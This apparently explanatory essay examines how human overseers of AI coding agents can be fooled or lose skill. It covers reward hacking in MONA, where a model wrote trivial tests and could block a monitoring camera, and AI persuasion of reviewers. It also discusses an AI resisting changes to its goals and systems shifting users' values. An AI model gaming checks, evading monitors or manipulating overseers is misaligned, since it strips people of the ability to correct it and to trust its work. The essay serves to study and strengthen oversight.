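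Developers can estimate the spread from the engineer's test results on each type of change. They can also train several reward models on different samples of her verdicts and measure how much the models' scores disagree. But if she is always impressed by a confident explanation, all of the models will learn to reward confident explanations, and their agreement will make a bad score look reliable. If the developers wrongly estimate a spread of 0.5 for every change, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and the same change still ranks first. Uncertainty penalties therefore work best on errors that vary from one verdict to the next, and do little about a bias that all the verdicts share.

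### Approving one step at a time

An agent that works in several steps can use an early step to weaken the check on a later one. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, asked an AI model to write tests for a program and then write the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the whole sequence, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that a poor program could pass. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on better tests the researchers had withheld.

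MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes what each step earns:

- ordinary training: reward for this step + rewards for all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's approval of how useful it is likely to be later

The model then gains nothing by writing easy tests, because the program's later success no longer adds to the reward for the tests. With the same feedback as before, the model trained this way earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. The researchers got similar results in a loan task, where the model was supposed to ignore applicants' nationality, and in a simple grid game, where it could block a camera that monitored its work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result in the grid game.

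The overseer has to approve a step based on the plan, without seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the outcomes that a fixed copy of the model produced, the model again learned to let nationality influence decisions. The engineers therefore have to judge an agent's tests before anyone runs the program against them. This rule is awkward because outcomes are normally the best feedback a person can get. The engineers can still study outcomes to improve their own judgment, as long as those outcomes don't affect the agent's reward for the same steps.

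MONA does not prevent faults that fit into a single step, such as a flattering answer or a convincing but wrong argument. Each step also has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. An agent trained this way will rarely learn a good plan if its overseer cannot see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but saw it as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

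### Comparing quick verdicts with slow ones

The most direct way to find out whether training is teaching the agents to exploit the engineers' errors is to check some of the engineers' verdicts against more reliable ones. At regular points in training, the team can draw a random sample of the agents' changes, collect the engineers' usual ten-minute verdicts, and have specialists study the same changes for as long as they need. If the engineers approve a growing share of the changes but the specialists find no more of them sound than before, the agents are learning to win approval without improving their work.

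Suppose the engineers approve 70% of the changes at the first check and the specialists find 60% sound. At the next check, the engineers approve 80% and the specialists still find 60% sound, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 20. With 250 changes in each sample and disagreement on about a third of them, the 95% interval for that growth runs from roughly 0 to 20 points. Samples of this size are barely large enough to detect the growth, and each takes 125 hours of specialist time at half an hour per change.

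The specialists can find more of the engineers' errors if the team also gives them a sample of the highest-scoring changes, where selection concentrates those errors. The team should keep this sample apart from the random one, because only the random one shows how good the agents' work is overall. It should also keep the specialists' verdicts out of the training data, or the agents will start to learn the specialists' blind spots too.

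The team should decide before training starts how large a gap will make it stop, because people will be reluctant to interrupt training when rising approval makes it look successful. If the gap exceeds that limit, the team can return to the last version that the specialists found sound and work out which types of change caused the trouble. Specialists can be fooled too, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own models may not notice that they have been misled. Where possible, some checks should therefore rely on facts that no one has to judge, such as the results of hidden tests or a fault that later appears in use.

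### When the system argues its own case

When an engineer asks an agent to justify a change, the agent has learned from approvals and may argue far better than she does. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds about UK policies. Elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

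The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. Listeners were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a speaker had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that speaker's claims that were inaccurate.

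When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to protect oversight, because an overseer who is persuaded only briefly can still give approval in that time.

Covert persuasion looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise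 argues that the effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

This reassurance applies less to overseers, because reading the system's arguments is often part of their job. But an engineer can check code by running it, whereas people in these experiments were giving opinions on policy or deciding whether to donate. None of these experiments measured how often AI persuades a trained reviewer to approve faulty work, so the team should not treat 21 points as an estimate of its own risk.

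Specific warnings help. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot had less influence on all 60 policy issues studied when people were told beforehand that it would try to persuade them and were shown its instructions. A plain label did little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports some protection from a short general warning. The team should therefore tell its engineers that approvals train the agents and explain which kinds of mistake the agents have benefited from before.

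It can also limit the agent to one short written argument for each change, no longer than a colleague would write, with a test or a line of code to support each claim. If the engineer still has questions, she can ask a separate AI system that is not rewarded for her approval, or hear an opponent argue against the change, as in a debate.

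## Keeping overseers practised and alert

An engineer who has spent a year approving agents' work may judge it less well than she did when the team tested her. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why, using the example of industrial plant operators. Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But someone who only watches gets no practice at running the process, so an experienced operator gradually becomes an inexperienced one. By the time she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and she needs more skill than usual.

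Bainbridge also points out that people recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. In 1983, many operators of automated plants had once run such processes by hand. Bainbridge warned that the plants were relying on those skills, which nobody could expect the next generation of operators to have.

An engineer can lose a skill, a newcomer can fail to learn it, and a skilled engineer can miss a fault because her attention lapsed. The team needs to know which of these has happened so that it doesn't assign practice to a skilled engineer who is exhausted, or a break to someone who never learned to trace a fault.

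### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence that AI erodes experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of the 648 they did without AI (22.4%) in the three months after. After the researchers adjusted for patients'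 age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

Other changes could explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed up appointments, and the centres did almost twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. The later patients may have been different, and the doctors may have been busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that differences between the patients remained after the adjustment, and notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest rates at the start also fell the most, as would happen if chance had raised their rates in the first three months. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

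Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. A much larger American study makes the first explanation less likely. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that the detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at veterans' hospitals that received an AI device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. The study did not test the doctors without AI, so they may still have lost some skill, but not enough to cancel out the benefit of the device.

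*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Two other studies looked for deskilling and found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), which rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate. However, the two studies measured different things, and the Norwegian doctors' results varied widely, as three of the six improved and three got worse.

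Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years while it used AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors working without AI had found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and towards trivial ones. If so, a doctor's detection rate, the usual measure of performance, could stay high while the doctor got worse at finding dangerous growths.

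The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians no longer had it by the final measurements. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may wear off once the AI is gone. Three months also seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have got used to looking less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI helped them search. If the cause is such a habit, an engineer's skill could return quickly once she works without AI, but she would perform worst while switching between working with it and without it.

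Airline pilots may lose some parts of a skill faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The study was small and did not follow the same pilots over time, so it cannot show how fast these skills decline. But an engineer's work is almost entirely thinking, so the pilots' retained manual skills offer the team little reassurance.

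### Taking over without warning

A person who has kept her skills may still not know what is going on when the machine hands over control, and she may have little time to find out. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings were unreliable for less than a minute, but one pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not recognise the stall. Less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The accident had several causes, including confusing warnings and little training in flying by hand at high altitude, so it does not prove that automation had worn away the pilots' skill.

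Bainbridge explains why such handovers are hard even for an expert. An operator running a process keeps in mind the current readings, her recent decisions and what she expects to happen next. She needs time to build up this picture. Operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over an automated plant immediately must act on whatever she can see in the first few seconds.

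An engineer also needs time to catch up if an agent stops halfway through a task and asks what to do. The team should therefore choose safe stopping points where the agent can wait half an hour for her to do so. For work that cannot wait, one engineer should follow the agent from the start and make some of the decisions herself. If a failure could do serious damage within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response, and argues that the process should not exist if nobody can build one.

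### Skills that people never learn

Newcomers are worse off than experts who get rusty, because they have no earlier skill to recover. Researchers now call this "never-skilling", according to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*. The best evidence on programmers comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and understanding the library's concepts.

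The engineers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill reviewers need most. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these results:

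| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
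| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what anyone would remember a month later. Still, the people who relied on AI to fix errors took the longest and learned the least, so a manager who allows this may not save any time.

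Larger experiments outside programming found a similar pattern. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some of them an AI assistant that already had the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and had everyone solve three more problems alone. In the second and better-controlled of the two fraction experiments, people who had used AI solved 71% of these problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. Most of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and these people solved 65%. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI.

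These sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, and the sudden loss of the assistant may have annoyed people or put them off trying. But Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students did worse at mathematics on their own after practising with GPT-4. A version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor partly prevented this.

AI can also help learners. The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The difference between the first and last periods disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from doctors who had trained with AI, though it covered only six doctors. A doctor still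 has to examine a spot that the system marks on a screen, and may learn something by doing so, whereas a junior engineer has nothing left to work out when an agent repairs a program.

### Attention that lapses

Bainbridge cites experiments from the 1940s and 1950s in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. Plant managers tried to counter it by having operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, reviewers who must comment on every code change could do so without taking in the code.

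Reviewing code is more demanding than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply. But the engineers are also searching for something rare, and people who rarely find anything tend to give up the search too early. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of searching luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

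Better agents could therefore cause their reviewers to miss a larger share of faults. Suppose the share of faulty changes falls from 5% to 1%, so that the day's 400 changes contain four faults instead of 20. If engineers reviewed them all and their miss rate doubled from 20% to 40%, 1.6 faults a day would get through instead of four. The company would still be better off, but the engineers would be catching 60% of faults when their old test results showed 80%. The planted errors in their live work can reveal this drop, and may also reduce it by making faults less rare. Bainbridge warns against making a machine fail more often just to keep people alert, because they will stop trusting it. The engineers' software reduces this risk by revealing which faults the team planted, so that the engineers don't blame the agent for them.

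Advice from an AI system can weaken attention further, through automation bias. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 45%. The researchers controlled the suggestions, so these figures show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often a real system would give it.

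Agents that keep asking for permission also cause what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They cite developers' complaints about this kind of approval work but give no figures for how common the fatigue is. The rise in approvals that Yu and colleagues found on GitHub is only indirect evidence, because reviewing a finished change is different from answering a prompt.

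Too many permission prompts are dangerous, probably because people tend to miss rare targets. If an agent asks an engineer for permission 100 times a day and one of the actions is harmful, the engineer is looking for a target that appears in 1% of prompts. If the team lets the agent read files and run tests without asking, and that removes 80 harmless prompts, the harmful action becomes one in 20. The engineer then has fewer prompts to review and a better reason to look closely at each one. The team has to choose carefully which actions to exempt, because nobody will review them beforehand.

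### What other professions require

Aviation rules require pilots to stay in practice. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, in the air or in an approved simulator. Airlines also regularly test pilots on emergencies in simulators, to check that they can still fly well as well as that they have practised recently.

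Radiology sets minimum reading volumes. In the United States, a doctor who reads mammograms must read at least 960 over two years. The screening programme in England expects 5,000 a year, more than ten times the American rate. The two health systems work differently, but the size of the gap suggests that nobody has found the number at which skill begins to fade. If a doctor can meet her minimum with an AI system marking the suspicious areas, meeting it is little evidence of how well she can read mammograms alone.

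The engineers' team could require that anyone who approves changes to customer-data permissions has traced and repaired at least two such faults without AI in the past 90 days. An engineer who falls behind would stop approving those changes until she had caught up and passed a short test. Like the aviation rules, this checks recent practice and ability separately. The minimum of two is a guess, which the team can revise if engineers who practise more catch more planted errors.

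Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or that companies provide simulators if they find that idea laughable. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process usually behaves, but practising fast reactions requires a realistic one. Neither can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise diagnosing problems from their own knowledge, as well as following procedures. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. The engineers can practise on a copy of the program, with one colleague inserting a fault for another to trace.

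This training matters more as automation improves, because operators get less practice at handling problems than they would in a plant that raises alarms all day. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Which measures have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues collected measures of this kind into an inventory for people who oversee AI agents. They tested none of them, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere:

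| Kind of measure | Example for the engineers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making people think before they decide | An engineer records her verdict before she sees the AI's | Experiments found less over-reliance on AI advice |
| Asking for fewer and better decisions | Software checks simple rules, and the agent presents related changes together | Indirect, from studies of rare targets |
| Monitoring | Planted errors | Airport screeners' scores on planted images predicted their results in covert tests |
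| Training and unaided practice | An engineer repairs a fault by hand every week | Indirect, from pilots and from experiments with learners |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | No one reviews for more than 45 minutes at a time | Attention declines in laboratory tasks, but the right interval for code review is unknown |
| Job design | Bonuses do not depend on the number of approvals | Mostly reasoning about incentives |

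The first of these has the most direct support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary AI advice with designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the ones that worked best. A team that chooses its review tools by engineers' preferences could easily pick a less effective one.

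Deciding first also takes effort. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and then also had to check the computer. The engineers should save this method for changes where a missed fault would do serious damage. For the most serious of these, Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking the engineer a question, such as what evidence would change her mind. The question will probably stop working if she has to answer it 20 times a day.

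Rotating reviewers between tasks can help their attention but harm their accuracy. An engineer who moves from Python to Rust after an hour may feel fresher, but she is now outside her competence domain. She should instead switch between types of change that she has passed tests on, or between reviewing and writing code. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Polish doctors worked in almost exactly this way, and their results without AI got worse, so the team should measure the effect of such a rotation before relying on it.

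Mitchell and colleagues propose training people to notice when their attention is fading. This seems one of the weaker safeguards, at least on its own, because the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were highly confident in most of the work where they had missed a silent fault. A fixed timetable of breaks does not depend on people noticing that they are tired.

### A week for the eight engineers

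The eight engineers have 12,000 minutes a week for review (8 × 5 days × 300 minutes). The routing plan uses 10,300 of them, second reviews 825 and planted faults 440, which leaves 435. Suppose each engineer now spends four hours a week on practice:

| Activity | Time per engineer |
|---|---|
| Tracing and repairing a real fault without AI | 2 hours |
| Judging prepared changes that contain rare faults, then seeing the answers | 1 hour |
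| Going through past verdicts with a colleague | 1 hour |

Practice takes 1,920 minutes a week. The engineers have 435 spare minutes, so the other 1,485 must come from time that would have covered 135 reviews at 11 minutes each. The agents therefore have to submit 135 fewer changes a week, or 27 a day, reducing the daily total from 400 to 373. The true loss is a little smaller because the engineers repair some real faults while practising.

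The eight engineers can practise in pairs, with one pair away from the queue each day from Monday to Thursday. Each pair should have one more experienced and one less experienced engineer. The less experienced engineer writes down what she thinks is wrong before her colleague says anything. She may ask an AI system to explain a concept but not to find the fault. On Friday all eight are available to work on any backlog.

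On an ordinary day, each engineer reviews in 45-minute blocks, with ten minutes of something else in between. The breaks take up about an hour that the plan already leaves for other work, so they don't reduce the number of reviews. The team can compare how many planted errors engineers catch early and late in a block. If there is no difference after several months, longer blocks are probably fine.

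Whether the practice is worth its cost depends on how much skill it saves. The plan sends the engineers 150 of the more consequential changes a day, or 750 a week. If 5% are faulty, that makes 37.5 faults. Suppose the agents cut all 135 changes from this group. The engineers then review 615 changes with 30.75 faults, and if practice keeps their catch rate at 80%, they miss 6.15. About 128 of the 135 missing changes would have been sound. At the earlier figure of $1,000 for turning away a sound change, losing them costs $128,000 a week. If M is the cost of a missed fault and c is the catch rate the engineers would fall to without practice, practice pays for itself when:

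- (37.5 × (1 − c) − 6.15) × M > $128,000

If a missed fault costs $50,000, practice is worthwhile when the catch rate would otherwise fall below about 77%. If a missed fault costs $10,000, the rate would have to fall below about 50%. No study shows how far four hours of practice a week would protect a reviewer's catch rate, so the team cannot yet say whether practice is worthwhile in its case. Practice is easier to justify when missed faults cost more, so the team could begin with the few kinds of change where a mistake is very expensive.

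Managers will be tempted to cancel practice whenever the queue is long. The engineers may object to practice less than one would expect. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual. Skilled people often want to use their skills, and Bainbridge describes a job of only watching as very boring and very responsible.

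### Skills that are not worth keeping

Some skills can fade without harm. Few programmers today can write the machine instructions that their programs turn into, and software is no worse for it. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because a quick search is enough to fix a syntax error. They expect knowledge of syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a broader objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan.

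The objection holds for many skills but includes no test for identifying them. An engineer needs a skill if she uses it to recognise faulty work or would need it to take over from a failed agent. She therefore needs a good deal of practice at tracing errors but none at remembering the order of a command's options.

The difficult cases are skills that support judgment without anyone noticing. Like the neonatal nurses, an engineer may rely on cues she cannot name. She may spot a missing permission check because she has written hundreds of them, and she might lose that ability a year or two after she stops writing code. Shen and Tamkin's results are consistent with this, since the people who wrote code and fixed errors themselves did better at finding errors in the quiz. But those people were learning something new, and an expert may be able to stop writing code for years without harm.

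The team could test this by having four engineers stop writing code by hand while the other four continue, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches. At one planted error per engineer per day, each group would review 20 a week. Detecting a fall in the share caught from 80% to 70% takes about 290 planted errors per group, or about 15 weeks. One engineer's bad few months could still distort the result in a group of four, so a large company with hundreds of reviewers is better placed to try this. It should also run the experiment for longer than 15 weeks, because skills may take years to fade.

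Sometimes another method, such as a machine-checked proof, replaces a person's check, and nobody needs the skill any more. The company should then say so and stop asking for a person's approval. It should not let the skill lapse while still requiring the approval. If engineers stop practising how to trace permission faults, the team should remove permission changes from the lists of cases those engineers can judge.

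## Rechecking competence when AI changes the field itself

An engineer can become unqualified without losing any of her skills, because AI can change the work she has to judge. The mix of cases may shift, a cue may stop predicting faults, she may stop getting feedback, or she may face a question nobody has had to answer before.

### Becoming unqualified without changing

Suppose an engineer catches 90% of small faulty changes and 60% of large ones. If 80% of the faulty changes are small, she catches 84% overall. If a new version of the agents makes more large rewrites, so that only 20% of the faulty changes are small, she catches 66%. She is as good at catching each type as before, but the team's overall figure for her is now 18 percentage points too high.

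People who screen research papers have already faced a shift like this. In October 2025, the main online archive for unreviewed computer science papers stopped taking literature surveys unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. Its moderators used to receive few surveys, mostly by senior researchers. Once AI made surveys easy to write, hundreds arrived each month, and most were little more than annotated lists of references. A finished survey also became a weaker sign that its author knew the field. The archive now relies on journals and conferences to judge surveys, which helps only if their reviewers are coping better with AI-written papers than the moderators were.

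Overseers can lose feedback on their decisions when AI repairs damage before anyone traces it. If one agent fixes the faults in another agent's changes without reporting them, the program keeps running and the engineer who approved the changes never learns that they were faulty.

AI companies must now decide, for the first time, how far to let AI systems carry out the research that produces their successors. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. The signatories know a great deal about building AI models, but nobody has had practice, with feedback, in deciding how much of this research to hand over to AI.

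### What users' ratings missed

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations in which Claude could leave people with false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. A small AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

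Severe risk of false beliefs was rare, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%), but a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would still have 76,000 such cases a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. In another 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner an AI-written message and regretting it.

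These figures are rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a person's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The study also covered only one company's assistant and looked at each conversation separately.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rose but stayed below 10%. Conversations on sensitive topics became more common, but the risk also rose within those topics, so the changing mix of topics cannot fully explain the increase. The researchers could not identify the cause. New models came out during the period, and the users who left ratings may have changed too. For example, if better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and other conversations will make up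 a larger share of the sample.

In one study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk, even when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Anyone who used ratings to check the assistant would therefore find some of its worst conversations reassuring. Ratings are a misleading cue here, but it is unclear whether AI made them so, because the study does not show that they were ever a better guide.

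Feedback was also missing, because most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and someone who later regretted taking the assistant's advice might never return to say so. A company could learn more by asking a sample of users a month later how the advice had turned out, though people who still believed something false would probably rate the advice highly again.

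### Wei Dai's argument about human values

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, argued that people's values may fail in unfamiliar situations just as machine-learning systems do. He suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, and that the edges of this region are hard to find. Outside it, their value judgments might be essentially random.

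Even an AI system sincerely trying to help could take people beyond the limits of their competence. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral thinking could not keep up, or offer them pleasures far harder to resist than today's games and social media. While searching for what people want most, it could find options that appeal to them only because of a quirk in their judgment. If they asked it for moral arguments, it could produce some that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

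Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation. He thought it would be easier than defending against it, because an attacker can check whether the target has adopted the new values, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information. People who are certain of their values can have an AI block any message that might change those values, but people who are unsure would lose the chance to learn if they did this.

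In one of his examples, a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to have feelings, and someone has to decide whether to shut it down. Nobody's instincts developed in situations like this. Leaving the game running is not a safe default either, because it might use up resources that could do more good elsewhere.

### Can people tell when they are lost?

One researcher replied that the comparison with machines is weaker than it seems. Image classifiers can fail on pictures very similar to their training images, while human reasoning has worked in environments very different from the one people evolved in. People can also reason slowly and notice when they are confused.

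Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, but doubted this would be enough. Both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason towards what they want to believe, or one can feel so certain that it overrides the other. Given time and friendly discussion, reasoning may eventually reach the right answer, but it can still be wrong for long periods. He gave Nazism and cults as possible examples of people exploiting these weaknesses in others, and expected an AI to find more such weaknesses. Someone who notices that they are confused about their values also may not know what it would be safe to do.

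Another objection was that values cannot be wrong, because they can only be measured against themselves. Dai had no full answer, but he thought some values are less arbitrary than others, for example because people learned them in familiar situations or can justify them with deep philosophical reasons. A value that came from a random extrapolation seemed to him more like one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

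An AI could also defer to people whose judgment is protected. Dai suggested basing an AI's goals on idealised people, such as simulated copies of human minds in a safe, familiar setting where nobody could manipulate them. Running such copies would take too much computing power, so the AI would treat what it learned from real people as a hint about what the idealised people would conclude.

A critic objected that people in a protected setting would lack important experience. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he underwent it himself. Dai replied that idealised people could choose such experiences when they were ready for them, and the critic accepted this. But because real people might become corrupted, the AI would have to resist their attempts to change its basic goal. This is a serious drawback, because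 overseers would then be unable to correct the AI if its picture of the idealised people was wrong.

The same critic hoped to train the people who supervise AI until they no longer had these weaknesses. Dai answered that a small group of supervisors would then have great power over everyone else, and that power could corrupt them too.

Dai thought that even an AI that tried hard not to corrupt anyone would face choices it could not settle from what it knew of a person's values. It might not know how to ask the person for help without corrupting their judgment, but if it was too cautious to ask, it might do nothing or keep choosing options that only seemed safe.

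A team can at least test whether people's answers depend on how a question is worded. Suppose an agent asks whether the company's program should scan customers' private messages for signs of suicidal thoughts. The team can ask two groups, mentioning the lives at stake first to one and the loss of privacy first to the other. If the groups' answers differ widely, the team should not treat either answer as a settled view. Similar answers prove less, because both versions may be slanted in the same way.

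Nobody has measured how large Dai's region of sensible judgment is. His argument is a good reason to be careful with unfamiliar moral questions, but it can't be used to predict how soon people will leave that region.

### When the system can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turned part of this worry into mathematics. In their model, a person's state of mind, θ, determines how they rate each action, and the system's actions can change θ. A system that maximises people's approval at each moment has the following total score, where s is the situation and a is the action:

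- total score = Σ R(θₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. After three, his ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes his total rating does better by converting him if it can show him at least three.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose ratings should count, and found a problem with each:

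| Ratings that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | The system ignores any later change of mind |
| Those the person would have given without the system | The system cannot help them develop better values |
| The person's at each moment, but the system may not influence them | The system may have to do almost nothing |
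| Only the rating of the next action | The system can still use clickbait, and cannot plan ahead |
| Those of one state of mind that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push the person away from it |
| Those of every possible state of mind, each of which must prefer the system to no system | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Asking people again from time to time what they want may not help, because once Bob believes in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them. The examples are very simple, and the mathematics can't show which changes in values are bad, since a good teacher also changes what a pupil values. Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles such questions.

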